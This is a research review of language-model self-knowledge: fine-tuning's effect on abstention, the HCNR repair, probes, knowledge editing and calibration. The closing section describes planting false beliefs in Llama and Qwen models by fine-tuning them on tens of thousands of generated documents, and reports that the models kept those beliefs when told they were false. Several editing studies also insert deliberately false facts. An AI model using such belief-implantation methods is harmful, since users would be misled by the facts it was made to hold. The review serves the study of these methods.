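Fine-tuning often stops a model from saying "I don't know", even when a question has no answer. Either the model has lost the ability to recognize what it knows, or it still has that ability but no longer uses it when answering. Shi and colleagues argue for the second explanation. If they are right, developers can repair a fine-tuned model with little effort, because they only have to restore how it expresses its self-knowledge.

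### Evidence that the awareness survives

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. They tracked its honesty on FalseQA, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that rest on a false premise. An honest model should decline to answer a false-premise question such as "Why does the Moon shine more brightly than the Sun?" The model's honesty fell substantially during fine-tuning.

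They then trained the fine-tuned model on examples that teach a model to say "I don't know" when it can't answer. Its honesty recovered within 60 gradient steps (updates to the weights). They took this quick recovery as a sign that the underlying awareness was still there.

Probes gave more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of the fine-tuned model to tell answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions, and all of these probes reached a high AUC. They also trained probes on the original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned one. A probe detects a signal along a fixed direction in the model's internal space, so these probes would have failed if fine-tuning had erased or moved the signal. They still worked well after both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

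### Putting old weights back

Shi and colleagues used this finding to develop a repair called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR). It returns some of the model's neurons (rows of its weight matrices) to their pre-fine-tuning values. It needs only 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples, and it works in four steps.

1. Find neurons that matter for honesty and not for the task. A neuron's importance s is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, which shows how strongly a small change to the neuron would affect the model's performance. HCNR calculates s on both sets of examples and ranks the neurons by s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task). A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets 5.5, while one that scores 4 for both gets 0. The top half of each matrix go through to the next step.
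2. Find the layers where fine-tuning changed these neurons most, relative to their original size, and keep the top 40% of layers. Half the neurons in 40% of the layers make up 20% of the model's parameters.
3. Give the selected neurons their old values, and leave all the others as fine-tuning left them.
4. Compensate for the mismatch. The restored neurons now work alongside neurons that fine-tuning changed, so the model's internal outputs on the honesty examples still differ from the original model's. HCNR adjusts the restored weights to cancel as much of this difference as it can.

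The compensation formula comes from an old method for deleting weights from a network while disturbing its output as little as possible. For each weight k that keeps its fine-tuned value, the adjustment to the restored weights is

c_k = (w_k,new − w_k,old) / [H⁻¹]_kk × H⁻¹_:,k

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output difference, which describes how the effects of different weights combine. The correction is larger the further fine-tuning moved weight k, and column k of H⁻¹ spreads that correction over the weights that can best offset it.

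Shi and colleagues compared HCNR with five other repairs. The simplest puts examples of admitting uncertainty in the prompt. Rehearsal mixes "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning data, and RAIT trains the model on such examples after fine-tuning. DPO and ORPO train the model to prefer "I don't know" replies to rejected alternatives.

The table gives each method's average scores over five honesty benchmarks for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

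| Repair | F1 (%) | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Extra examples | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65 | – | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.6 | 14.3 | 30.65 | – | – |
| Rehearsal | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.15 | – | – |
| RAIT | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.05 | 5,000 | 8.8 |
| DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.00 | 5,000 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.60 | 9,000 | 31.0 |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30 | 256 | 3.9 |

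HCNR had the best average scores and took the least time, and it lowered the model's accuracy on HotpotQA by only about a third of a point. It also had the best average scores after the model was fine-tuned on medical questions.

### Better judgement or more refusals

A model can raise its F1 just by refusing more often. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 67% with a refusal gap of zero. The rehearsal model came close to this on FalseQA, with an F1 of 67% and a gap of 2 points.

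HCNR's results on FalseQA show a milder version of the same effect. F1 rose from 56.5% to 68.3%, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points. If half of FalseQA's questions are unanswerable, these figures imply that the model's refusal rate rose from about 50% to 89% on unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 71% on answerable ones. RAIT also raised F1 and narrowed the gap. The 60-step recovery came from the same kind of training and the same benchmark, so a general increase in refusals may account for much of it.

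This pattern fits Shi and colleagues' argument fairly well. If fine-tuning leaves a model's uncertainty unchanged but raises the level needed to trigger a refusal, a repair that lowers that level would produce more refusals of both kinds. But the repaired model would be irritating to use if it refused most of the ordinary questions in FalseQA. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, the task it was fine-tuned for, hardly changed, so the extra refusals don't seem to have spread to that task.

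HCNR widened the gap on the other four benchmarks. The largest increase, from 14 to 36 points, was on NEC, a set of questions about things that don't exist. So the repair isn't limited to false premises, and HCNR's higher F1 on these benchmarks doesn't come from refusing both kinds of question equally.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A more basic weakness of the probes is that they can detect a question with a false premise without any information about what this particular model knows, because such a question is unanswerable for everyone. A probe might pick up on an odd combination of ideas. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA gives a model no reason to lose its ability to recognize odd questions, and keeping that ability is little evidence of whether the model can still tell which ordinary facts it knows.

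The other benchmarks only partly answer this objection, because their unanswerable questions are also unanswerable by design. NEC comes closest to testing a model's own limits. A model can't look up whether an animal exists, so it has to notice that it doesn't recognise the name, as it would with a real animal it had never read about. HCNR's large improvement on NEC is therefore some evidence that the fine-tuned model could still use such a signal once repaired. However, Shi and colleagues ran their probes on FalseQA, so the evidence that the signal survived inside the unrepaired model comes only from questions with false premises.

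A stronger test would use ordinary questions that other models can answer. Researchers would sort them by whether this model answers correctly before and after fine-tuning, then check whether a probe's predictions change for the questions where the model's correctness changes. Many facts do change, as the previous section described, because models forget some old facts as they learn new ones.

The gap between probe results and the model's responses also exists without extra fine-tuning. *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a forum post, tested the same Llama model, as Meta released it, on 3,369 questions from the SelfAware benchmark. Some are unanswerable because, for example, they ask for opinions or predictions, or contradict themselves. A probe at layer 15 separated these from the answerable questions with 97.4% accuracy (averaged over the two kinds), but the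 model declined only 24% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27% of the answerable ones.

The post suggests that the probe might be measuring something like plausibility instead of answerability. The probe scored the unanswerable questions that the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Shi and colleagues, whose fine-tuned copy of the model refused SelfAware's unanswerable questions 51 points more often than the answerable ones. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA is unlikely to have made the model so much more honest. Differences in prompts and grading probably explain most of the gap, so a model's abstention rate is an unreliable measure of how well it can tell what it knows.

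### Recovery, relearning and outdated doubts

Sixty steps of training might also be enough to teach a model to say "I don't know" to strange questions even if it had never learned to do so, because the behaviour is simple. Shi and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same 60 steps to a model with no earlier training in honesty. Without that comparison, the speed of recovery is weak evidence that the awareness was already there.

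HCNR may have the same problem even though it involves no further training, because it copies a fifth of the parameters from the original model. Those parameters could restore lost self-knowledge as well as the ability to express it, so a successful restoration doesn't show what self-knowledge the fine-tuned model still had before the repair.

The choice of neurons also matters less than the method's name suggests, because the compensation step contributes about as much. This step pulls the model's internal outputs towards the original model's on honesty examples. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the compensation step, average F1 rose from 52.0% to 65.4%, about two-thirds of the full improvement. Restoring the chosen neurons without compensation raised it to 66.0%. With random neurons and no compensation, F1 reached only 54.2% and the refusal gap was narrower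 than before the repair.

That raises a difficulty when fine-tuning teaches a model new facts. The original model was right to be unsure about facts it had not yet learned, so a repair that restores its old responses to uncertainty may make it decline questions it can now answer. The steady accuracy on HotpotQA suggests that this wasn't a large problem there. However, Shi and colleagues did not separate facts the model learned during fine-tuning from facts it already knew, and outdated uncertainty would appear on the newly learned ones.

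### Knowing how much there is to recall

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) used invented diaries to test models' self-knowledge about facts they had learned during fine-tuning. They created between 1,000 and 64,000 fictional people, each with one to eight short diary entries. Each entry was a separate training document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and a few details such as the time of day. They fine-tuned models on all the entries and then asked for each person's complete diary, in order.

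No entry gives the total number of entries, so to answer correctly, a model has to recall every entry and stop after the last one. If it didn't know how much it had learned about Tom, it would stop too soon or invent an extra entry. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors. To teach the models the task, Prato and colleagues added the questions and full answers for 90% of the people to the training data, and used the other 10% for validation and testing.

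Small models remembered the entries but recalled a seemingly random number of them. Larger models learned to recall the right number, provided they had enough training data. The size they needed depended on the model family. A 125-million-parameter model from Meta's OPT family kept improving up to 64,000 diarists, while a Pythia model with 160 million parameters did much worse on the largest datasets. Google's Flan-T5 models improved only at 783 million parameters or more, and only on the two largest datasets. The smallest OPT model improved up to 4,000 diarists but got worse with more, probably because it had run out of capacity.

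The results for 32,000 diarists show that a model can know facts without being able to tell how many it knows. OPT-125M answered 91.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 13.1% for the smallest Flan-T5. A model that remembered every entry but chose a number from one to eight at random would score 12.5%. Flan-T5 scored almost perfectly when Prato and colleagues merged each person's entries into a single document, so memory wasn't the obstacle.

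The models did as well with eight entries as with one, so the difficulty was in stopping at the right point. When Prato and colleagues started an answer with the second entry, OPT and Pythia models continued with the third and fourth. This suggests that a model doesn't need to store a total such as "Tom has five entries". It could move from each entry to the next and stop when none are left, which would still be a narrow kind of self-knowledge.

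Pretraining also hurt the smallest Pythia model, which scored 21.6% when it started from its pretrained weights and 45.5% when it started from random ones. OPT-125M did better with pretraining (91.9%) than without it (82.2%).

The experiment shows that a model can develop accurate self-knowledge about new facts while it learns them. It doesn't show that existing self-knowledge updates by itself, because Prato and colleagues were at the same time training the models to do the recall task for thousands of other diarists. They had first tried teaching the diaries before the task, but the models forgot the diaries. Most developers who fine-tune a model on new documents don't train it on a recall task as well.

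### A familiar name and a remembered fact

Without that kind of practice, a model may judge its ability to answer a question by whether it recognises the name in it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal of this recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

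They found the signal using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. One direction was active mainly for known subjects and another mainly for unknown ones, across all four types of subject. The "unknown" direction responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while the "known" direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

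These directions affect what the model says. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also refused when asked about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

They had found the directions in the base version of Google's model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the version trained for chat. Chat training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This supports Shi and colleagues' proposal that later fine-tuning could weaken the connection and leave the signal intact.

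Lindsey describes a case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the mechanism that judged whether the model knew a subject appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieved information about it. He points out that a model can therefore answer questions about its knowledge without examining the knowledge itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer by default, and recognising a name suppresses that default. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a correct title.

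Because the two mechanisms are partly separate, an update could change one without the other:

- A model learns where an obscure engineer was born, but her name still registers as unknown. It declines a question that it could now answer.
- A model reads many documents that mention the engineer and never give her birthplace. Her name becomes familiar, and the model guesses.
- Fine-tuning on other people disturbs what a model knew about a famous actor. His name is as familiar as ever, so it gives a wrong answer with full confidence.

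These are predictions, since Ferrando and colleagues did not teach their models new facts. Their results also show that the mechanisms affect each other. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the place where the model produces its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads pay less attention to the name, even when the model knew the subject well. An outdated "unknown" signal could therefore stop a model from retrieving a fact it has learned, as well as making it decline to answer.

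Familiarity with a subject also doesn't show which facts about it a model knows. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that predicted errors in the chat model Gemma 2B, excluding questions it refused to answer. The best one separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. This was better than chance, but much weaker than the Llama probe's near-perfect separation of answerable from unanswerable questions.

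### Labels that go out of date

Developers can also train a model to admit what it doesn't know, using labels based on its own answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents a method called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. Before training, the model answers each question five times, and the share of correct answers becomes that question's knowledge score, KS. The score sets how much the question counts in training:

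weight = (5 × KS + 1) / 6

A fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. For facts with a score of zero, the training text gives the correct answer followed by a special marker meaning "I don't know".

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B and compared it with R-Tuning, an earlier method that labels facts as simply known or unknown. On a set of general questions, the new method attached the marker to 11% of the model's correct answers, compared with 50% for R-Tuning. Of the answers it marked, 92% were wrong, versus about 70% of all its answers. But it marked only 56% of wrong answers, while R-Tuning marked almost 90%.

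The knowledge scores describe the model before training, and training can make them false. Suppose a firm's model scores zero on the question of who runs the Oslo office, so the training text reads "Ingrid Dahl" followed by the uncertainty marker. The marker is accurate at first, but each pass through the data teaches the model the name as well as the marker. Once the model has learned the name, it gives the right answer but still adds the marker, which is now wrong.

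Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts slowly. The low weight on such facts slows learning further, and the researchers trained for only three passes, so most labels probably stay true in a run this short. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports false markers only for test questions, which were not in the training data. The rate of false markers might be higher for facts that the model learned with the marker attached.

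Replacing the answer with "I don't know" avoids teaching the fact, so the label stays true for longer. It becomes false when a later update includes a staff list that names Ingrid Dahl. The model has then learned both who runs the office and to say that it doesn't know. To prevent this, the firm would have to rescore its questions after each update and retrain the model on those whose labels changed.

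A model can adjust its use of the marker to the information available to it. When the researchers added a paragraph containing relevant information to the prompt, the share of correct answers with a false marker fell from 11% to 3.5%. This adjustment may be harder when the information is in the model's weights, because the model then has to detect that it has learned something.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use a method called ESMA, whose labels can't go out of date during training. ESMA creates many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy answers a factual question and, in a separate conversation, answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it knows the answer. A "yes" scores 2 points if the copy's factual answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while a "no" always scores 1. ESMA then shifts the model's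 weights towards the changes that scored best. Because it compares each copy's "yes" or "no" with that copy's own current answer, a fact counts as known as soon as the copy gets it right.

To measure the effect, Park and colleagues used a score that separates good judgement from a habit of saying "yes":

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" when its answer is wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 40% give a d′ of 0.78, and equal rates give 0. The share of cases in which the self-report matches the answer's correctness can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash said "yes" 96% of the time and was usually right, so the two matched in 91% of cases, but its d′ was only 0.68.

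ESMA raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's d′ on trivia questions from 0.20 to 0.93, about the same as GPT 5.2's 0.94. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes raised it to 0.75. This fits the idea that a limited change to a model's weights can make it much better at expressing its self-knowledge, although the largest changes in any update might account for most of that update's effect.

Park and colleagues then tested self-knowledge about new facts. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on questions about fictional events, and its accuracy on them rose from 1.5% to 51.6%. Its d′ barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.20, so its reports of what it knew remained almost useless. They next applied ESMA, using only ordinary trivia questions, and d′ on the fictional events rose to 0.65. They conclude that the method connects a model's self-reports to its newly acquired knowledge.

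The other reported figures suggest a weaker conclusion. After ESMA, the model's self-reports matched its answers on 48.97% of the fictional questions, and it got 48.91% of those questions wrong. With a d′ of 0.65, the two figures can be this close only if the model answered "no" nearly every time it was asked whether it knew the answer, so the improvement in d′ depends on very few "yes" answers. The model could answer about half the questions but reported knowing almost none of the answers, as one would expect if it were still judging by unfamiliar names.

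In this experiment, Park and colleagues also applied ESMA after the model had learned the new facts. They did not test the opposite order, in which a model learns to assess itself and then learns more facts, as it would in a product that receives regular updates.

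## How sure an edited model is of the fact it was given

Fine-tuning usually changes many facts at once, and nobody chooses which old ones it disturbs. Knowledge editing changes one fact that a developer has picked. This allows a narrower test of self-knowledge, which checks whether an edited model's confidence in its new answer matches how reliably it gives that answer. Most studies of editing don't measure this, because they only count whether the new answer appears.

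### Writing a fact into one layer

Meng (2022) introduced the best-known editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and gave evidence that feed-forward blocks in a model's middle layers store facts. Like the simple memory model that Kaplan and colleagues used, ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a block as a memory with a key for each subject. ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject's name, and the matrix returns a value, the information that later layers receive about that subject.

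Suppose a researcher wants a model to name Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship. ROME does this in three steps:

1. It runs DiCaprio's name through the model in several contexts and averages the results to get the key, k*.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value, v*, that makes "Syria" the likely answer.
3. It changes W so that k* now returns v*.

The last step has an exact solution:

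W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and ROME uses it to pick the change that disturbs other keys least. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For another subject with key k, the output shifts in proportion to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which may be small but is almost never zero.

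Other editors vary this procedure or replace it:

- MEMIT writes many facts in one operation and spreads the change over several layers. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that it pursues the same objective as ROME. ROME insists that the key return exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts the best overall compromise between new and old facts.
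- AlphaEdit computes a similar change, then removes the part that would alter the matrix's output for a sample of facts it is meant to preserve.
- MEND trains a small separate network that converts the ordinary fine-tuning signal for a fact into a weight change.
- In-context editing, or IKE, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt.

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with an edit about Superman. Efficacy means the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, which asks what fictional universe he belongs to. Generalization means it also gives the new answer when the question is reworded to ask in which universe he exists. Specificity, or locality, means its answers to unrelated questions, such as who holds baseball's home-run record, stay the same. All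 three tests score only the model's answers, so an edited model can pass them at almost any level of confidence.

### Accuracy rises more than confidence

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, compared models' confidence with their accuracy before and after editing. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version that had gone through preference training, which adjusts a model towards responses people prefer. They edited all ten models with ROME, MEND and in-context editing, using 837 test items from the WikiData counterfact dataset and 1,301 from ZsRE, a set of factual questions.

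Every edit was deliberately false. The example about DiCaprio is theirs, and they counted "United States of America" as the correct answer before the edit and "Syria" as the correct answer after it. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer, multiplied over its tokens. To see the direction of any error, they used a signed miscalibration score:

MCS = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)

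This score is the signed version of the expected calibration error (ECE), positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. It equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, however the answers are grouped, so adding the accuracy to the score gives the average confidence.

The table gives values before and after editing with ROME, on paraphrased WikiData prompts. It leaves out the two Qwen models, which scored 0% before editing on both datasets. Those scores probably reflect a formatting or scoring problem, since these models know many facts.

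| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | MCS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.4 → 52.9 | 15.2 → 42.5 | −3.2 → −10.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 21.6 → 40.3 | 32.0 → 43.3 | +10.4 → +3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 → 69.0 | 12.7 → 54.7 | −12.3 → −14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 20.5 → 64.2 | 24.3 → 55.6 | +3.8 → −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5 → 67.3 | 9.4 → 51.6 | −3.1 → −15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 16.4 → 65.2 | 14.8 → 52.6 | −1.6 → −12.6 |
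| Mistral 7B | 17.8 → 37.9 | 16.3 → 35.8 | −1.5 → −2.1 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 20.6 → 43.9 | 25.9 → 43.4 | +5.3 → −0.5 |

Confidence rose in every model, but accuracy rose more. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy went up by 55 points and confidence by 42. In-context editing usually left models underconfident too, by as much as 19 points in Mistral 7B. A company helpline might answer automatically when confidence is high and pass other questions to staff. As Hasegawa and colleagues point out, an underconfident model in that system would pass questions it had answered correctly to staff.

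MEND gave less consistent results, partly because its edits often failed. On paraphrased WikiData prompts, the MEND-edited chat version of Llama 2 gave the new answer only 14% of the time and was overconfident by 21 points. But if an edit fails and the model keeps giving its original answer with high confidence, the scoring counts the model as overconfident even if that answer is true.

Preference training raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, while editing lowers it. Averaged over the models in the table, editing took the base versions from 5 points underconfident to 11, and the chat versions from about 5 points overconfident to 5 points underconfident. The chat versions ended up less underconfident because they had started out overconfident.

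Other work supports the claim that chat versions start out too confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without chat formatting, and attributes this to post-training.

The two errors cancel only on average, and probably only for the edited facts. If an edit lowers a chat model's confidence in one answer, there is no reason to expect its other answers to be better calibrated.

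### How much of this is underconfidence?

Part of the result is arithmetic. When accuracy is close to 100%, the score would almost always be negative, because a model that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one point but underconfident by many. ROME's accuracy on the WikiData prompts used for editing was between 93% and 99% in all but the Mistral models, with scores from −2 to −6 points. In-context editing brought Llama 3 8B to 99.9% accuracy on ZsRE paraphrases, with a score of −7.

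The results in the table don't have this problem, because accuracy after editing was between 38% and 69%. The shift also seems to have been broad. In the base versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, the ECE on these prompts was the same size as the signed score. That can happen only if a model errs in the same direction in every confidence group, so these models were underconfident about both weakly and strongly held edits.

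A more serious problem is that the comparison in effect uses different questions before and after editing. The unedited models were asked about facts they mostly couldn't recall, with accuracies of 13% to 25%, while the edited models were asked about facts they had just been edited to recall. A fairer comparison would match edited facts with unedited ones that the same model answers correctly just as often when the wording changes. Llama 3 8B was underconfident by 12 points before editing, and ROME added only two points.

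Hasegawa and colleagues count the edited answer as correct even when it is false. Suppose the edited model gives the false answer, "Syria", a probability of 55% and the true answer, the United States, 40%. By their standard, the model may be underconfident in "Syria", even though that answer is false. In a genuine update, such as a change of chief executive, the old answer would also keep some of the probability, and low confidence in the new answer would be a real fault. A fact about a company the model had never encountered would have no old answer, so the finding may not apply to facts that are simply added.

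The appendix also contains at least one impossible pair of figures. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, it lists a signed score of −0.074 and an ECE of 0.038, but the ECE can't be smaller than the absolute value of the signed score. Differences of a few points therefore deserve little weight. The overall direction is harder to dismiss because, after ROME edits, the score on paraphrases fell in all ten models on WikiData and nine of ten on ZsRE.

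The study did not measure discrimination, so one can't tell whether the models' confidence still separated successful edits from failed ones.

### The same fact in different words

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods stop once the new answer is clearly the most likely one, without raising its probability to match the edited model's accuracy. ROME's stopping rule supports this only for the exact prompt used in the edit. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* that ROME stops when its loss falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. On edited prompts, Llama 3 8B was 99% accurate and 94% confident, about what this rule would produce. When the wording changed, its confidence dropped to 55%, which the rule doesn't explain.

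Some editing methods push the probability even higher. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that models gave edited facts an average probability of 98% to 99% after AlphaEdit or EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches. Unedited models recalled ordinary facts with much lower probabilities. The study calls this overfitting, because the method fits the model too closely to the sentences used for editing.

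An overfitted edit can also make a model too confident of the new answer on questions where that answer is wrong. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with questions that mention the edited subject but have a different answer. For example, if an edit changes DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian, a question about the capital of his country should produce "Damascus", but an overfitted model might still favour "Syria". Editing with ROME raised the new answer's average probability on such questions from 0.27% to 41%. Hasegawa and colleagues only asked questions to which the new answer was correct, so their tests could not have detected this kind of overconfidence.

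Gu, Zhang and colleagues looked at rewording in more detail, and after only a single edit. They wrote six paraphrases of each question. For the question of which artist created *Call the Doctor*, these ranged from a plain rewording to one that asks for the "sonic architect" behind the album. They sampled five answers to each paraphrase and converted every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lay close together. Two averages then describe the spread:

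- U_within is the average distance of an answer from the centre of the answers to the same paraphrase. It shows how much the model varies when the question stays the same.
- U_between is the average distance between the centres for different paraphrases. It shows how much the answer depends on the wording.

Total uncertainty is U = (U_within + U_between) / 2, and the reported result is its relative growth:

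ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before

If uncertainty (U) rises from 0.20 to 0.30, it has grown by 50%. Uncertainty grew by between 12% and 86% in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and editor tested with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In Llama 3 8B, it grew by 24% to 49% with AlphaEdit and by 44% to 58% with ROME, depending on the dataset.

They attribute the growth to interference from changing weights, and argue from a mathematical analysis that such edits can't avoid it. But uncertainty in Llama 3 8B also grew by 16% to 79% with in-context editing, which doesn't change any weights. A conflict between the new fact and what the model already believed would explain both results. Damage to the weights may add to that conflict, but ΔU doesn't measure the two separately.

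To check whether their uncertainty measure reflects answer quality, the researchers had people rate answers to 20 edited questions and to related questions. ROME had the largest growth in uncertainty and the lowest ratings after editing. However, its answers were also rated lowest before editing, and ratings fell most with MEMIT. Comparing three editors on so few questions gives the measure only weak support.

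Even so, the ratings showed a flaw in the standard tests. Success scores often depend on the first token of an answer, so an answer that goes wrong a few words later can still count as a success. AlphaEdit scored 96.6% on efficacy in this sample, but the average rating for its edited answers fell from 3.9 to 3.5 out of 5.

A model that becomes more uncertain after an edit may still have accurate self-knowledge. If it gives the new answer to some phrasings and the old one to others, its samples should disagree, and a confidence estimate based on agreement should fall. Gu, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the increase in uncertainty with accuracy on each fact, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model became more uncertain about all the edits or only those that had worked badly.

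### Old answer, new answer or "uncertain"

Gu, Huang and colleagues asked edited models to choose an answer. They found 1,000 questions to which Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a firm answer that differed from the dataset's, then edited the model to give the dataset's answer. For example, the model had named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit replaced him with John Russell Hind, the actual discoverer. Most of these edits correct errors instead of adding them, which removes one of the objections to the previous experiment.

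After editing, the model answered a multiple-choice question by choosing between its old answer and its new one. One version of the test added the option "I am uncertain / not sure". The researchers tested AlphaEdit and two newer editors: RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to plan a series of edits, and UltraEdit, which needs no training of its own.

The table compares these choices with two ordinary measures. Exact match is the share of questions for which the model produced the new answer by itself. The other measure uses teacher forcing, which means that the test supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model writes its answer.

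| Editor | Match with teacher forcing (%) | Exact match without it (%) | New answer chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

When the model had to choose an answer, it selected the new one after editing with AlphaEdit but mostly did not after editing with RLEdit, even though it could generate the new answer almost as often. Gu, Huang and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for a model's failure to select a new answer that it can generate.

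They describe a "marked surge" in how often the model chose "uncertain" after RLEdit and UltraEdit, but they plot the results without giving the numbers. The surge could be a sensible response from a model with two competing answers. Confirming this would require checking whether the model chose "uncertain" on the facts where its other answers were unreliable, which they did not report.

Answer probabilities give a very different impression of RLEdit. After its edits, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one when the model answered freely. A developer who measured confidence this way would have expected the model to choose the new answer almost every time.

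The test's format also affects the model's choices, so small differences mean little. When the researchers tried other wordings on the unedited model, it chose the dataset's answer about 40% of the time with two options and about 50% with "uncertain" added, though an extra option should not make an existing one more popular. RLEdit's 8-point gain is no larger than this effect, and the researchers describe RLEdit and UltraEdit as doing worse than the unedited model in another version of the test. AlphaEdit's 46-point gain is much too large to explain this way.

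Even AlphaEdit's edits were fragile. The edited model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time without an added passage, 69.4% with an unrelated passage, and only 5.9% with a short passage supporting the old answer. The unedited model chose the new answer more often (14.0%) with that same supporting passage. A model that reads documents before answering could therefore stop giving the new answer after reading one outdated page.

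Facts that change more than once are even harder to edit. After the first round of edits to 1,000 facts, the model chose the answer it was given 79.4% of the time. The researchers then edited the same facts to a false answer and back again, after which the model chose the restored answer 56.8% of the time.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found similar weaknesses with other question formats. It tested nine editors on four datasets and reports that all nine collapsed when the questions contained a simple negation, and did much worse when the model had to say whether a statement of the new fact was true or false.

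This matters for P(True), which relies on the same kind of true-or-false judgement. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. Weight edits seem to do the reverse, since the editor directly changes the answer the model produces. An edited model might then give the new answer with near-certainty but judge it false when asked. Neither study measured both kinds of confidence on the same edits.

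### Teaching a fact through documents

A slower way to change a fact is to train the model on many documents that take the new one for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with weight editing, for which they used AlphaEdit. They taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, usually one at a time. For each fact, another model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, and they fine-tuned Llama on these mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

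Researchers tested how deeply models held the facts they were given, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed this fact should use it when writing code for a smart oven, account for the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend the fact in an argument. Models trained on documents usually did all of this, except with the most absurd facts. Models given the fact in a prompt used it in their work but often gave it up when challenged. Models whose weights were edited directly did poorly on almost every test, often picking up one aspect of a fact without its consequences.

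When the researchers told the models trained on documents that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, the models' belief in the new facts fell only slightly. The reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, included the fact that 350°F was the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. Longer reasoning did not reliably lower its belief in such facts.

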